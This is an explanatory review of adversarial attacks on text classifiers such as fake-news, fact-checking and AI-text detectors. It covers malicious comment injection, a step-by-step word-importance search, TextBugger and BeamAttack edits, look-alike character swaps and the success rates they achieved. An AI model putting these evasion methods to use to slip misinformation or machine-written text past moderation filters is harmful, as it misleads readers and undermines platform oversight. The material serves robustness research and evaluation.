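# Misleading text that tests classifiers through surface errors, flawed reasoning and emotional narratives

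## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and how attacks are scored

A text classifier is a model that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set, such as spam or not spam, real or fake news, or a claim supported or refuted by the evidence. Large platforms use classifiers to filter what people post, sometimes before human moderators review it and sometimes without human review. Anyone whose posts keep getting blocked has a reason to look for wordings that the filter gets wrong. Researchers look for the same wordings to find out how easily a classifier fails before somebody else does. The misleading text they test with relies on flawed reasoning, emotional narratives, or surface errors such as misspellings.

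This kind of testing is older than today's language models. According to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, two teams showed in 2004 that altered messages could get past the simple spam filters of the time.

### What a classifier's label rests on

Most classifiers compute a number before they give a label. *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment* (Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion, 2023) describes this for news and claims. A classifier f computes a score s(x) for the text x. The label f(x) is 1 (non-credible) if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and 0 (credible) otherwise. Texts with scores of 0.51 and 0.99 therefore get the same label, but a much smaller drop in score would change the label of the first.

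Developers train the model on thousands of texts with known labels, adjusting it until its answers mostly match those labels. Nobody writes down the rule that produces the score. The model can use any pattern that separates the two groups of texts, whether or not that pattern has anything to do with truth.

In *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, Verma (2026) examined a popular fake-news collection. Its 21,417 real articles all come from one newswire, and its 23,481 fake ones from outlets that fact-checkers had flagged. The tag "(Reuters)" appears in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. A classifier given only each article's subject category got every label right, because no category contains both real and fake articles. Removing the categories, the agency's name and the duplicate articles hardly worsened the results. The most predictive words were then matters of house style,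 such as "said" and the names of weekdays in the real articles, and "video" and "featured image" in the fake ones. The classifier still did well after Verma deleted the thousand most predictive words, because the difference in style runs through the whole text. When Verma tested the same classifiers on short political statements that PolitiFact had checked, they were hardly better than chance at ranking false statements above true ones. Some of that drop must come from the change of genre, since the statements average 18 words and the articles over 400, but a model that had learned to recognise falsehood should have performed better.

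*Truth over Tricks* (2025) found that existing detectors similarly relied on sentiment, style, topic and perplexity (a measure of how predictable a text is to a language model). Fake and real news are largely alike on all four features, so none is a sound basis for classification. Relying on them still helped in some datasets, where the feature happened to correlate with the label. An attacker can exploit this reliance by changing such a feature without changing the correct label.

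### Adversarial examples and label preservation

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or added to so that a classifier errs, although the correct label has not changed. *Know Thine Enemy* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) illustrates this with a harmless case, in which a classifier correctly marks "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" as misleading but marks it as credible when "causes" is changed to "cuases". Any reader would still see the same false claim.

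The final condition is label preservation, meaning the edit must not change the text's correct label. Otherwise, a changed verdict doesn't show that the classifier made a mistake. If the attacker had written that orange juice does *not* cause death, "credible" would be the right verdict and the classifier would have passed the test. This condition is easier to meet with images, because an attacker can add noise too faint for the eye to notice, whereas readers can see every edit to a text.

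Preserving a text's label is a slightly looser requirement than preserving its meaning. Przybyła and colleagues report an attack that tried 26 rewordings of a sentence beginning "Despite the hysteria of the left" against a propaganda detector. The successful one replaced "Despite" with "Given", which moved the detector from 94.76% certainty that the sentence was propaganda to 54.65% certainty that it was not. The swap changed the meaning but kept the jibe about hysteria, presumably the reason the sentence was labelled propaganda.

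Human readers ultimately have to judge whether a text's original label still applies after an attack. *BeamAttack*, a method that replaces and removes words, did well on automatic measures. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that when people read a sample of its output, only 7% of the texts had kept their original meaning, while 63% had changed it and 30% were nonsense. BeamAttack's developers suspect the language model that proposed the replacement words, because it looks for words that fit the sentence, and an antonym can fit. The sample came from a single fact-checking dataset and almost entirely from attacks on one hardened classifier, so 7% is probably a poor guide to other attacks. The result still shows that an attack's success rate can include many texts that have lost their original meaning.

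Other researchers check from the start that rewriting a claim preserves its label. For *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), annotators read 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 persuasion techniques, and labelled each one true, false or not enough information. A claim passed if this label matched the original. The researchers kept only the fifteen techniques whose claims passed more than 80% of the time, and the average pass rate for those was 90.22%. Labels flipped between true and false in less than 1.5% of cases. Claims that failed had usually become too vague to judge.

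### False, misleading and adversarial text

Whether a text is false depends on the facts, whether it misleads depends on its readers, and whether it is adversarial depends on the particular classifier. A text often has some of these properties but not others.

A true text can mislead. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated that posts encouraging scepticism about COVID-19 vaccines, but not flagged by fact-checkers, had 46 times the total impact of flagged posts on people's intention to get vaccinated. Flagged falsehoods did more damage per view, but few people saw them, while stories about rare deaths after vaccination were among the most viewed on the site. The typical case in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* is an accurate article about a healthy young person who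 died after a shot. Such an article can still give readers the wrong idea of the risk. *RCMN* (2026) found that models have particular trouble explaining how a message misleads when the cause is something left out or taken out of context, because the missing information is not in the text.

Language models are open to the same effect, and the misleading text does not have to be false. *MisleadQA* (2026) took questions that six models answered correctly unaided and added a passage that was true but did not apply to the question. The models switched to the planted wrong answer 29.26% of the time, compared with 75.38% when the passage was on topic but false. With the true passage, one model switched 72.79% of the time, while the other five averaged 20.55%.

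Conversely, a false text may not fool a classifier. The classifier in the example catches the original orange-juice claim, which is false. Misspelling the claim makes it no more false and no more persuasive to a human reader, but one model then misclassifies it. An adversarial example can even start from a true report, if the attack gets a classifier to label real news as fake.

### What an attacker can see, try and change

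Attacks differ in how much the attacker is assumed to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model itself and can calculate which words most affect its decision. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit texts and observe the output. NIST divides black-box attacks further. In a score-based attack, the output includes the model's confidence, so the attacker can tell whether an edit helped even if the label didn't change. In a decision-based attack, the attacker receives only the label and can't tell whether an edit helped until the label changes.

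In a grey-box setting, the attacker has partial access to the classifier. Przybyła and colleagues chose this setting for their tests, giving the attacker the classifier's labels and scores, its training data and a general description of the model, but not its internal weights. They reason that platforms seldom share their filters, which rules out full access, but that attackers can often guess the type of model because popular designs are so widely reused.

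Each text that an attacker submits to a classifier is a query. Queries are limited in practice because a platform may well notice someone posting 150 versions of one claim. In the tests of *Know Thine Enemy*, a standard word-replacement attack on a fact-checking classifier needed 147 queries per success, while an attack trained beforehand on the same classifier needed about 7. Przybyła and colleagues consider the lower number much more realistic. It is realistic for the attack itself, but it excludes the training, which ran through 3,200 items twenty times with at least five trial edits per item, or at least 320,000 edits in total. Attacks are hardest when the query budget is small and the classifier returns only a label, and *LBA* (2026) describes an attack for that case. It also reports a check in which ten volunteers labelled the altered movie reviews to see whether the original sentiment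 had survived.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker may alter. In an article attack, the attacker edits the news item. In an attack on a fact-checking classifier, the attacker edits the claim, and some tests also allow changes to the accompanying evidence. A comment attack adds comments without changing the article. It only works on a comment-aware detector, a fake-news classifier that uses both the news item and users' comments, on the theory that readers' reactions carry information. *CogniDir* (Tong, Gong and colleagues, 2026) represents such a detector as f(x, C), where x is the article and C is its set of comments. The attack adds malicious comments to C and succeeds if a correct verdict becomes wrong.

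Comment attacks require less access than article edits. To edit an article, an attacker needs control over what the publisher puts out, but in many places anybody can post a comment. Comment attacks also preserve the label almost automatically, because comments don't change whether the news item is true.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and attack success rate

Accuracy is the number of correct labels divided by the number of items. It overstates a classifier's performance when one class is rare. If 95 of 100 items are real, a model that labels every item real scores 0.95 but detects none of the fakes.

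F1 guards against this by looking at one class at a time. For the class "fake", precision P is the share of items labelled fake that really are fake, and recall R is the share of fake items that the classifier labels fake. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Macro-F1 is the plain average of F1 for "real" and F1 for "fake", so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The model that labels every item "real" gets an F1 of 0.97 for real items and 0 for fake ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.49.

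Attack success rate measures the damage directly:

attack success rate = correct before the attack and wrong after it / correct before the attack

The attack success rate excludes items that the classifier already had wrong. It can be calculated by direction by restricting both counts to real items (real to fake) or to fake items (fake to real). Suppose a classifier gets 180 of 200 items right, 120 of them real and 60 fake, and an attack then flips 24 of the real items and 30 of the fake ones.

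| | Correct before | Flipped by the attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real items | 120 | 24 | 0.20 |
| Fake items | 60 | 30 | 0.50 |
| All items | 180 | 54 | 0.30 |

The overall rate of 0.30 doesn't show that half of the fake items the classifier used to catch now get through. It also depends on the mix of items. If the classifier had started with 60 real and 120 fake items correct, the same rates in each direction would give an overall rate of 0.40. With the original mix, accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.63 if the 20 original mistakes stay mistakes. If those mistakes were also split evenly between real and fake items, macro-F1 falls from 0.89 to 0.58.

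Verma points out that labelling a real article as fake suppresses journalism, while labelling a fake one as real lets misinformation through. Neither error is consistently easier to cause. Tong and colleagues attacked GenFEND, a comment-aware detector, on two collections of posts from the Chinese platform Weibo. In one collection, the detector's label flipped for 36.4% of real items and 47.9% of fake items. In the other, it flipped for 39.0% of real items and 31.6% of fake items.

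### The BODEGA score

Attack success rate is silent about how much of the text the attacker had to wreck. Przybyła and colleagues designed a score that takes this into account, named after their benchmark, BODEGA. For an original text and its altered version:

BODEGA score = success × semantic similarity × character similarity

Success is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 otherwise. BLEURT, a model trained to judge how close two sentences are in meaning, scores semantic similarity from 0 to 1. Character similarity is 1 minus the Levenshtein distance divided by the length of the longer text. The Levenshtein distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. The final score is the average over all items, with every failed attack counting as 0.

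Changing "causes" to "cuases" in a 35-character sentence takes two replacements, so the character similarity is 1 − 2/35, or 0.94. Using "provokes" instead takes six edits and gives 0.84. If the misspelling fools the classifier and BLEURT rates the similarity in meaning at 0.90, the attack scores 1 × 0.90 × 0.94, or about 0.85. In published results, each of the three components is an average. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (Lewoniewski, Stolarski and colleagues, 2024) lists an attack on a news classifier with a success rate of 0.96, semantic similarity of 0.63 and character similarity of 0.97, for a score of 0.59. The attack used 615 queries per item, a figure researchers report separately because it isn't part of the score.

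"Success" is also a little broader here than in the attack success rate. When BODEGA runs on all items, any label change counts as a success, even from wrong to right. Its targeted version counts only non-credible items that the classifier had correctly identified, which matches the fake-to-real rate above.

The score suits edits because an edited text can be compared with its original, whereas an added comment has no original. Comparing only the article before and after the attack makes both similarities 1, since the article hasn't changed, and the score then equals the success rate. If the comparison includes the comments, a 100-character comment gives a character similarity of 0.95 under a 2,000-character article and 0.50 under a 100-character post, regardless of its content. Tong and colleagues therefore had human raters judge whether each of 540 generated comments was on topic, sounded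 like something a user would write, used the intended kind of manipulation, and could plausibly mislead.

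## Three kinds of weakness and other ways to sort misleading text

In October 2025, Tong and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on malicious comments under news items. They divided the comments into perception attacks, which use minor language errors; cognition attacks, which use flawed reasoning; and socio-emotional attacks, which tell stories of fear or conspiracy.

Suppose a true news item reports that a town's tap water passed all 12 safety tests. A comment with language errors might read "The watr tests are not relyable." One with flawed reasoning might read "Nobody tests water that is safe, so the tests prove it isn't." An emotional one might read "My neighbour is too scared to give it to the baby. They're hiding something from us!" An attacker would post any of these hoping to make a comment-aware detector label the news item fake.

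If the three kinds of weakness are distinct, and each matches a way classifiers fail, then each probably needs its own defence. A spelling corrector might fix "watr", but it would do nothing about the argument that nobody tests safe water.

### The division's sources in psychology

Tong and colleagues say they based the division on cognitive psychology. They cite Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman on errors of judgement, Henri Tajfel on social groups, and a review of fake-news research by Gordon Pennycook and David Rand.

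Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, argued that people estimate probabilities with a few mental shortcuts, which usually work but fail in predictable ways. One is representativeness, where people judge whether something belongs to a class by how much it resembles a typical member. In one experiment, people read short character sketches and estimated the chance that each described an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some were told that the group held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, others the reverse, yet both gave essentially the same answers. The other two are availability, where people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and adjustment from an anchor, where they start from one number and adjust it.

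The three shortcuts don't correspond to the three kinds of comment. They all concern judgement, so they would seem to belong under cognition. Perception comes in only as an analogy: people overestimate distances in poor visibility because blurred objects look farther away. But other kinds of comment may also use these shortcuts. A vivid story about one sick child could make illness seem common through availability, though Tong and colleagues would presumably class the story as socio-emotional.

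Tajfel's work fits the socio-emotional category a little better. Tajfel, Billig and colleagues (1971), in *Social categorization and intergroup behaviour*, sorted people into groups on a fairly irrelevant basis and had them share out real rewards and penalties. People favoured their own group and tried to widen the gap between the groups, even when this meant giving up other advantages. Tajfel and Turner (1979) cited these experiments as evidence that people can act as group members without any open, official conflict. This is some reason to think that "they're hiding something from us" could work even when "us" means very little. However, dividing money between groups is very different from believing a rumour, and the experiments didn't study fear or conspiracy.

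Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, come closest to the subject, since they review why people believe and share false news. They keep apart two quantities that are easy to confuse:

discernment = belief in true news − belief in false news

overall belief = (belief in true news + belief in false news) / 2

A reader who believes 60% of true headlines and 30% of false ones has a discernment of 0.30 and an overall belief of 0.45. If suspicious comments lower both percentages by ten points, overall belief falls to 0.35, but discernment stays at 0.30. The reader has become more sceptical but no better or worse at telling true from false.

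The main dispute in the review is whether discernment fails because people reason to protect their political identity or because they don't reason carefully enough. Pennycook and Rand favour the second explanation. In pooled data from 14 studies in the United States, more reflective people had better discernment than less reflective people. This gap was about twice as large as the gap in discernment between politically congenial and uncongenial headlines, and people were slightly better at judging the congenial ones. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news*, a survey of the psychological research, calls the evidence on politically motivated reasoning inconclusive. These explanations of belief don't sort text into kinds, because a careless reader can be taken in by a bad argument, a made-up number or a frightening rumour.

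The psychology supports the general idea that people misjudge news in predictable ways, but it doesn't yield these three categories. Tong and colleagues also cite some computer-science papers that match the categories much more closely. Moradi and Samwald tested language models on altered input, Yeh and colleagues collected news comments containing logical fallacies, and Liu and colleagues used emotion to detect conspiracy theories. The division looks more like a grouping of existing research on text than a finding about the mind. This is a reasonable way to choose categories, but it doesn't guarantee that the set is complete or that the categories don't overlap.

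### From language errors to invented facts

The perception category changed as Tong and colleagues revised the paper. In the October 2025 version, a figure illustrated it with minor language errors, while the method section described it as "perceptual exaggeration and distortion". These are different things, because an exaggeration can be spelled correctly. The 2026 versions call the category fact distortion. Their example is a comment posted under a health bureau's report of no new cases, claiming that a hospital had really reported 47. The latest version also contrasts all its attacks with older ones that "rely on surface-level lexicon alterations", a description that fits misspelling.

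The results stayed the same when the category was renamed. In each version, the attack success rates are 20.6% for this category, 24.1% for flawed reasoning and 28.3% for emotional comments. The share of the category's comments that passed the human check is also 92.1% in both one version's appendix, where the category is marked P, presumably for "perception", and the latest version, where it is called "fact distortion".

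Most likely, the researchers renamed the category without generating new comments, and the comments had distorted facts all along. In that case, the figure in the first version was misleading and the new name is an improvement. However, the October 2025 version attributed the category's low success rate to "shallow lexical noise", and a later version still mentions lexical noise after the renaming. This could explain why a misspelling had little effect, but not why a correctly spelled claim about 47 hidden cases also had little effect. The 20.6% is therefore poor evidence about surface errors, even though the first version's figure suggests that it measures them.

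The distinction matters because an invented statistic is harder to detect than a misspelling. Readers correct "the watr tests" to "the water tests" without trying, and software often can too. "Three of the 12 tests failed" makes a new claim, and somebody has to look up the test results to find out that it is false.

They also differ in whether an attacker's edit to an article preserves its label. Changing "passed" to "pased" leaves the water report true. Changing "failed 0 tests" to "failed 10 tests" adds only one character but makes the report false, so a detector that labels it fake is correct. This difference doesn't appear in a comment attack, because the article itself stays the same. That may be why the change of category caused so little trouble in the experiment, since the same formula for attack success works for both.

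### What other schemes bring out

Researchers usually sort attacks on classifiers by the size of the edit. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* distinguishes attacks that change characters, attacks that replace, add or remove words, and attacks that paraphrase whole sentences. Size is easy to measure and useful to know, because it indicates how much of the text the attacker had to alter. But it reveals very little about content. The extra digit in "10 tests" and the missing letter in "pased" are both character-level edits. The scheme also assumes an original text to edit, so it doesn't cover a newly written comment.

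Sorting misleading text by persuasion technique, as in the 2026 experiment that rewrote claims using 23 of them, shows differences in rhetoric. An appeal to fear and a false choice between two options count as separate techniques, so researchers can find out which one a fact-checking system handles worse. The three-way division would put them in two broad categories, each containing many other kinds of text. However, sorting by technique leaves out typing errors, because they aren't a way of persuading anyone.

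Spitale and Germani (2026), in *FakeSpotter*, offer a scheme designed to allow for mixtures. FakeSpotter is a tool that estimates how likely a text is to be misinformation of the kind that spreads. The language model GPT-4o mini scores each text three times on 19 dimensions, from 0 to 1. A simple statistical model then turns the averages into a risk index from 0 to 100. Of the dimensions, 17 fall into four layers:

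- Linguistic: emotional language, language that directs the reader, and references that support or challenge a claim.
- Narrative: features of folk tales, such as a threatening enemy, a helper, a turning point and a punishment.
- Logical: seven fallacies and related faults, including internal contradictions and appeals to popularity.
- Critical thinking: poor use of statistics, and treating a correlation as a cause.

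The other two scores are for irony and for the language model's direct impression that a text is false or deceptive.

A text gets a score on every dimension, so nobody has to decide whether it is "really" emotional or "really" illogical. This makes overlap measurable, and there turned out to be a great deal of it. In short texts, the correlation between emotional and directive language was 0.92. The language model's impression of falsehood had a correlation of 0.84 with confusing correlation and cause. Spitale and Germani also report a variance inflation factor, which shows how well the other scores predict a given one:

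VIF = 1 / (1 − R²)

R² is the share of one score's variation that the other scores account for. For directive language in short texts, the variance inflation factor was 78.15, which gives an R² of about 0.987, so this score adds almost no information to the other 18. Spitale and Germani take the correlations as a sign that the features of misinformation occur together. That is plausible, but the same language model produced all the scores, and a negative overall assessment of a text could have raised many of them at once.

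The four layers also show that the signs of misinformation vary with length. In texts of up to 80 words, the strongest signs were internal contradiction and confusing correlation with cause. In longer texts, the strongest sign was emotional language. A detector built on these features could therefore react differently to an emotional comment and an emotional article. FakeSpotter has no dimension for surface errors such as misspellings or odd characters.

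The survey *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) sorts attacks by what the attacker uses a language model for. It lists four content-level threats. The first is generating false text, such as a complete news article. The second is persuasion tailored to an audience, including through fear, anger or urgency. The third is camouflage, where an attacker rewrites a misleading text so that detectors miss it. The fourth is attacks on particular applications, such as news recommendation and question answering.

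These categories also overlap. A single article could be generated from scratch, tailored to worried parents, rewritten to get past a detector and aimed at a recommendation system. But the survey separates two ways of changing a story's emotional tone that the socio-emotional category groups together: adding fear so that parents believe the story, which is persuasion, and removing fear so that a detector passes it, which is camouflage.

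Wei and colleagues classify malicious comments differently, as attacks on the social setting of a news item. In their terms, the three-way division covers only one part of the field. Their survey also mentions attacks that reuse comments users have already written. Such a comment may be well spelled, reasonable and calm, and sincere where it first appeared. It misleads only because somebody has moved it, and the three-way division has no category for that.

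### Four hard cases

Four more comments under the water report show where the categories strain. In the table, the fourth comment is a true story.

| Comment | Division of October 2025 | Division of 2026 | FakeSpotter |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Leave town before the water kills you!" | Socio-emotional | Emotional manipulation | Linguistic |
| "Only an idoit would drink it." | Perception, perhaps also socio-emotional | Emotional manipulation, if anything | Linguistic, but no score for spelling |
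| "Three of the 12 tests failed." | Perception, going by the method section but not the figure | Fact distortion | No layer, only the direct impression of falsehood |
| "My son was ill for weeks after the 2019 leak. I still can't drink from the tap." | Socio-emotional | Emotional manipulation | Linguistic and narrative |

An appeal to fear can be justified. If the water were poisoned, "leave town" would be good advice. The comment about the water misleads because its factual claim is false, so it also distorts fact. Fear can also take the place of a reason, as in "It would be terrible if the tests were wrong, so we can't trust them." That comment is both emotional and illogical, so counting it under only one kind of weakness would be arbitrary.

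A successful attack with the misspelled insult doesn't show whether the spelling or the hostility changed the label. A researcher could find out by testing four versions of the text, with and without the insult and with correct and incorrect spelling. If only the misspelled versions change the label, the attack works through spelling. If only the insulting versions do, it works through hostility. If only the version with both does, neither category alone describes the attack.

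The calm fabricated figure contains no surface error, emotion or flawed reasoning. If three tests had failed, the report would be wrong, so the argument is valid, but its premise is false. Dividing misleading text into surface errors, flawed reasoning and emotional narratives therefore leaves out one of the most ordinary ways to mislead. The 2026 categories include it as fact distortion but omit surface errors.

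The parent's moving story is true, and the parent may not mean to deceive anyone. The story could still lead a detector to label the water report fake. Calling it "emotional manipulation" would then blame the parent for the detector's mistake.

FakeSpotter compares its risk index with the language model's direct impression of falsehood to flag both false text written calmly and true text written emotionally. When only the risk index is high, the text may be true but written like misinformation, or it may be a falsehood that is new to the language model. When only the direct impression is high, the text may be false but unlikely to spread. In a test on 153 texts, the two signals disagreed on 31. FakeSpotter classified about 70% of these correctly, compared with roughly 80% of the rest. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the results suggest that such mixed cases are fairly common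 and somewhat harder to classify.

Tong and colleagues' comparisons with real posts show the same overlap. Their real-world example of fact distortion is an urgent appeal for help finding a family member after an earthquake, which surely works through sympathy too. Their example of emotional manipulation is a comment containing an invented fact, that the victims of the Boston Marathon bombing were soldiers who had lost limbs in Afghanistan. The comment ends with a mild remark that the matter deserves further thought.

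Their human check couldn't have detected this problem. Two raters judged whether each comment was consistent with its intended category, but a comment can do that and fit another category just as well. The raters agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but only on whether each comment should pass. A better test would give raters the comments without labels and let them choose one category, several or none.

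### Readers' weaknesses and classifiers' weaknesses

"Weakness" can refer to a reader or to a classifier. The psychology that Tong and colleagues cite is about readers, while their attack success rates are about classifiers. Getting from one to the other takes an argument, which they don't spell out. It would have to go roughly like this:

1. People judge news less well when they rely on emotion or don't reason carefully.
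2. Emotional or badly argued text makes people do this.
3. A classifier reacts to such text in the way that people do.
4. Therefore, emotional or badly argued text will mislead a classifier.

There is good evidence that people are worse at judging news in these conditions. *Reliance on emotion promotes belief in fake news* reports that people prompted to rely on emotion rated fake stories as more accurate than did people prompted to think analytically or people given neither prompt. Pennycook and Rand describe how, when experimenters got people to deliberate more, belief in false news fell but belief in true news did not.

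It is less clear that the text itself puts people in that state. The emotion experiment changed how people approached the stories and didn't compare frightening stories with calm ones. Tong and colleagues' raters did consider whether each comment could plausibly mislead, but a comment could pass even if it was only weakly misleading. The 90.6% overall pass rate therefore shows that the comments were relevant, natural and of the intended kind, but not that they would fool readers.

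The weakest step is the claim that classifiers react as people do. A classifier doesn't feel emotion, and if emotional language is more common in the fake items of its training data, it may learn to treat that language as a sign of fakery. FakeSpotter's model for longer texts did this, giving emotional language its largest positive weight. Adding fear to a false article would therefore raise FakeSpotter's risk index, even though readers who respond by relying on their emotions would be more likely to believe the article.

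Spitale and Germani argue that this offers some protection, because an attacker would have to remove the features that make misinformation persuasive to get past FakeSpotter, and the result might not spread. This seems reasonable for a text that depends on fear and villains, but it is less reassuring for "Three of the 12 tests failed", which has no such features to remove and could still worry a whole town. Spitale and Germani accept that attackers may adapt and say the framework still needs testing on text written to evade it.

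The case for the link is stronger when the classifier reads comments. Suppose frightened or doubtful readers comment more often under fake news than under real news. A detector that reads comments could learn that pattern, and an attacker could then make it flag a true report by posting a frightened comment under it. The reader's fear would matter only because it created a correlation in the training data. A detector built on a large language model might also have learned more human-like reactions from human writing. That would have to be tested, and the answer could differ between models.

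Tong and colleagues' comments changed classifiers' labels, and the emotional ones did so most often. Emotion may be the cause, but this result doesn't show that it is. Their three example comments under the health bureau's report differ in style, but all deny that the official figures are right, so a detector might be reacting to the denial alone. Researchers could test this by adding a plain comment of the same length, such as "I don't think these figures are right", and measuring how often it changes the label. The results would be evidence of a weakness to emotion only if the emotional comment changed the label more often than the plain one.

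## Attacks through misspellings, odd characters and word swaps

A surface error attack changes how a text is written but not what it claims, typically through misspellings, stray spaces or characters from other alphabets. Researchers often test these edits alongside word swaps and paraphrases because a similar search can find all of them. However, the edits affect a sentence such as "The tap water passed all 12 safety tests" differently.

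| Change | Result | What is different |
|---|---|---|
| Surface error | "The tap water pased all 12 safety tests." | The spelling |
| Synonym swap | "The tap water cleared all 12 safety tests." | One word |
| Paraphrase | "None of the 12 safety tests found a problem with the tap water." | The wording of the whole sentence |
| Changed fact | "The tap water passed 11 of the 12 safety tests." | The claim |

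Only the fourth version changes the correct label. Synonym swaps cause the most trouble in practice, because software has to select the synonyms. If it replaces "passed" with "skipped", the swap changes a fact in the text.

### How one letter changes a model's input

Before a model can process a text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. The model computes its score from those numbers.

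Many older classifiers used whole words from a fixed dictionary. *TEXTBUGGER* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) points out that such a dictionary is tiny compared with the number of possible strings of n letters, about 26ⁿ. A misspelled word is therefore usually missing from the dictionary, and the model treats it as "unknown". If "terible" and "delightfull" are both unknown, the model can't tell them apart.

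Newer models split unfamiliar words into pieces called tokens. "Passed" might be a single token, while "pased" might become "pas" and "ed", neither of which has much to do with passing a test. A letter from another alphabet can have the same effect without any visible misspelling, because the Cyrillic "a", for example, looks like the Latin one but has a different character code. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) notes that look-alike letters and invisible spaces change many tokens even when the text looks similar.

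*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured how replacing characters with look-alikes affects a detector of AI-written text. The detector, built on the language model RoBERTa, is a text classifier with the labels "AI" and "human", and the replacements can't change who wrote the text. It caught every unaltered sample. It missed 13% of samples when 5% of characters were replaced, about 15 per text, and 41% when 20% were replaced. Replacing 30% did not increase the share it missed any further.

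The same edit can affect models very differently, so a ranking of character edits by strength would hold only for a particular classifier. In *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), look-alike letters made two well-known detectors miss 97.9% of AI-written texts, while a third, which measures how predictable a text is after shuffling, missed 0.6%. *TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026) tested a Hindi detector against five kinds of edit and found that misspellings were the most effective and look-alike letters the least.

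### Finding the words that matter

Most edits don't change a classifier's label, because most words barely affect it. When Li and colleagues altered a random 10% of the words in each text, they fooled three classifiers only 0.5% to 2.7% of the time. When they searched for words that did affect the label and altered those, they fooled the same classifiers 80.2% to 95.2% of the time, in most cases while altering less of the text.

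The search uses a simple measure of a word's importance:

importance of word w = score of the whole text − score of the text without w

Here the score is the classifier's confidence in its original label. Suppose a detector is 0.95 confident that "Drinking orange juice causes DEATH!" is misleading. Without "DEATH" the score is 0.60, so that word's importance is 0.35. Without "causes" it is 0.70 (importance 0.25), and without "orange" it is 0.93 (importance 0.02). The usual search then goes as follows:

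1. Start with the most important word, "DEATH", and propose edits: "DAETH", "D EATH" and "LIFE".
2. Discard edits that alter the meaning too much, as judged by a similarity measure. This should remove "LIFE".
3. Submit the remaining versions and keep the one that lowers the score most. If "DAETH" gives 0.71 and "D EATH" gives 0.66, keep "D EATH".
4. If the label hasn't changed, go on to the next word. Changing "causes" to "cuases" might bring the score down to 0.44, which is below the threshold of 0.5, and the search ends.

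A white-box attacker can skip the deletions.

TextBugger, an early attack of this kind by Li and colleagues, tries five edits on each chosen word: inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a similar-looking character or one from an adjacent key, and replacing the word with one of similar meaning. On long texts, it ranks the sentences before the words to reduce the number of queries.

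Li and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews and on Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. They attacked three classifiers of their own and commercial services from Google, IBM, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Success rates ranged from 65.7% to 100% on the longer reviews and from 58.2% to 82.1% on toxic comments. Amazon's service got every review wrong after an average of 1.2% of the words were changed. In another test, one of the successful edits was changing "no" to "No". The companies said they would fix the problems, so these figures describe the services as they were in 2018.

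### Keeping several candidates at once

The search above is greedy, meaning that it keeps only the best edit at each step, so it can miss a better combination of edits. For example, "D EATH" lowers the score more than "DAETH" on its own, so the search discards "DAETH", even though "DAETH" might work better in combination with a later edit.

BeamAttack avoids this by keeping several partly edited texts at each step. It hides an important word, uses a language model to suggest words that would fit the gap, and tries each one in every text it has kept. It can also delete the word or leave it unchanged. It keeps the few results that most lower the classifier's confidence, then moves on to the next word. Once enough versions have changed the label, it returns the one that an automatic measure rates closest in meaning to the original.

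*Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* reports attacks on three classifiers: BiLSTM, an older kind of neural network; BERT, a widely used language model; and a version of RoBERTa trained to resist attacks. The tests used 2,231 items from five collections covering partisan news, propaganda, fact-checking, rumours and COVID-19 misinformation. The abstract gives a success rate of over 99%, but the detailed results give 97.16% (6,503 of 6,693 attempts). The rate rounds to 100% for eight of the fifteen combinations of classifier and collection, and the lowest is 80%, for BERT on rumours.

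The search does little to ensure that its replacement words make sense. One altered claim says that the band Rage Against the Machine "stopped being pants". The search inserted "facts" 559 times and "advertisement" 488 times, presumably because those words shifted the classifiers' scores in the attack's favor.

*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) describes GAversary, an attack that also searches many candidates at once. It starts with 60 versions of a text, each with up to five words replaced. It favours the versions that come closest to fooling the classifier, combines their replacements in pairs, adds a new replacement to each, and repeats. In its best case, GAversary cut a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while an earlier word-replacement attack cut it to 27.6%. However, GAversary changed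 almost twice as many words.

It also chooses replacements that fit the surrounding words. Singh and colleagues illustrate the method by changing "green grapes" to "green apples". This swap is harmless if the classifier only judges whether a review is positive, but it would ruin a test of fact-checking.

### Rephrasing under a query limit

These searches can take a very large number of queries. The version of BeamAttack tested above extends an earlier attack of the same name, which was built for a 2024 competition. In *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the earlier version averaged about 500 to 15,500 queries per altered text, depending on the victim and the data.

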